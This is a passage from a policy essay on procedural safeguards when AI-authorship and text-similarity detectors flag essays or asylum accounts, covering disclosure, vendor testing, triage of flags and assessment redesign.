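Disclosure can help people cheat, because a dishonest preparer who learns which sentences triggered a match can rewrite them next time. This is a particular problem for software that searches for exact wording. But the accused person needs only the passages in their own case, and the agency can show its search rules to the judge without making them public. It can publish its error rate without helping anyone avoid detection. Secrecy is also less effective than it used to be, because chatbots can reword a story in seconds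 and companies openly sell tools to disguise AI text.

Although vendors keep their methods secret, an outside tester can count how many human-written essays a detector flags without seeing its code. Several research teams have already tested commercial products this way. An institution's contract can include a right to test and require the vendor to keep old versions available for appeals. Access to the code or training data may still matter in some disputes, for example if the vendor trained its detector on the essays used to test it. An institution that can't get enough access to answer such a question shouldn't use the score as proof.

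Holding a hearing for every flag would cost too much, as in the earlier example of 5,600 hearings for 10,000 applicants. The admissions office could instead rank everyone without using the flags, then question only the flagged applicants among the top 1,500, or about 840 people if flags were spread evenly. Most of them could answer in writing, and only disputed cases would need a meeting. The office would also avoid accusing thousands of people it was going to reject anyway.

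Without detectors, staff will probably judge by instinct, and inexperienced readers wrongly flag far more human writing than the best detectors do. This is a strong objection to a ban that leaves professors free to act on a hunch, but it doesn't justify exempting detectors from safeguards. A professor's hunch needs most of the same safeguards. The accused student should see the passages that seemed suspicious, have a chance to explain them, and get a decision from someone other than the professor.

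Universities can also reduce their need for text-similarity and AI-authorship flags. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026), an opinion article by Justina Tan and Ben Chester Cheong, argues for redesigning assessment instead of inspecting single essays for AI use. Presentations and supervised writing would help, though they take more staff time. Asylum agencies can't change their process so easily, because they need an account of past events that only the applicant may be able to give.
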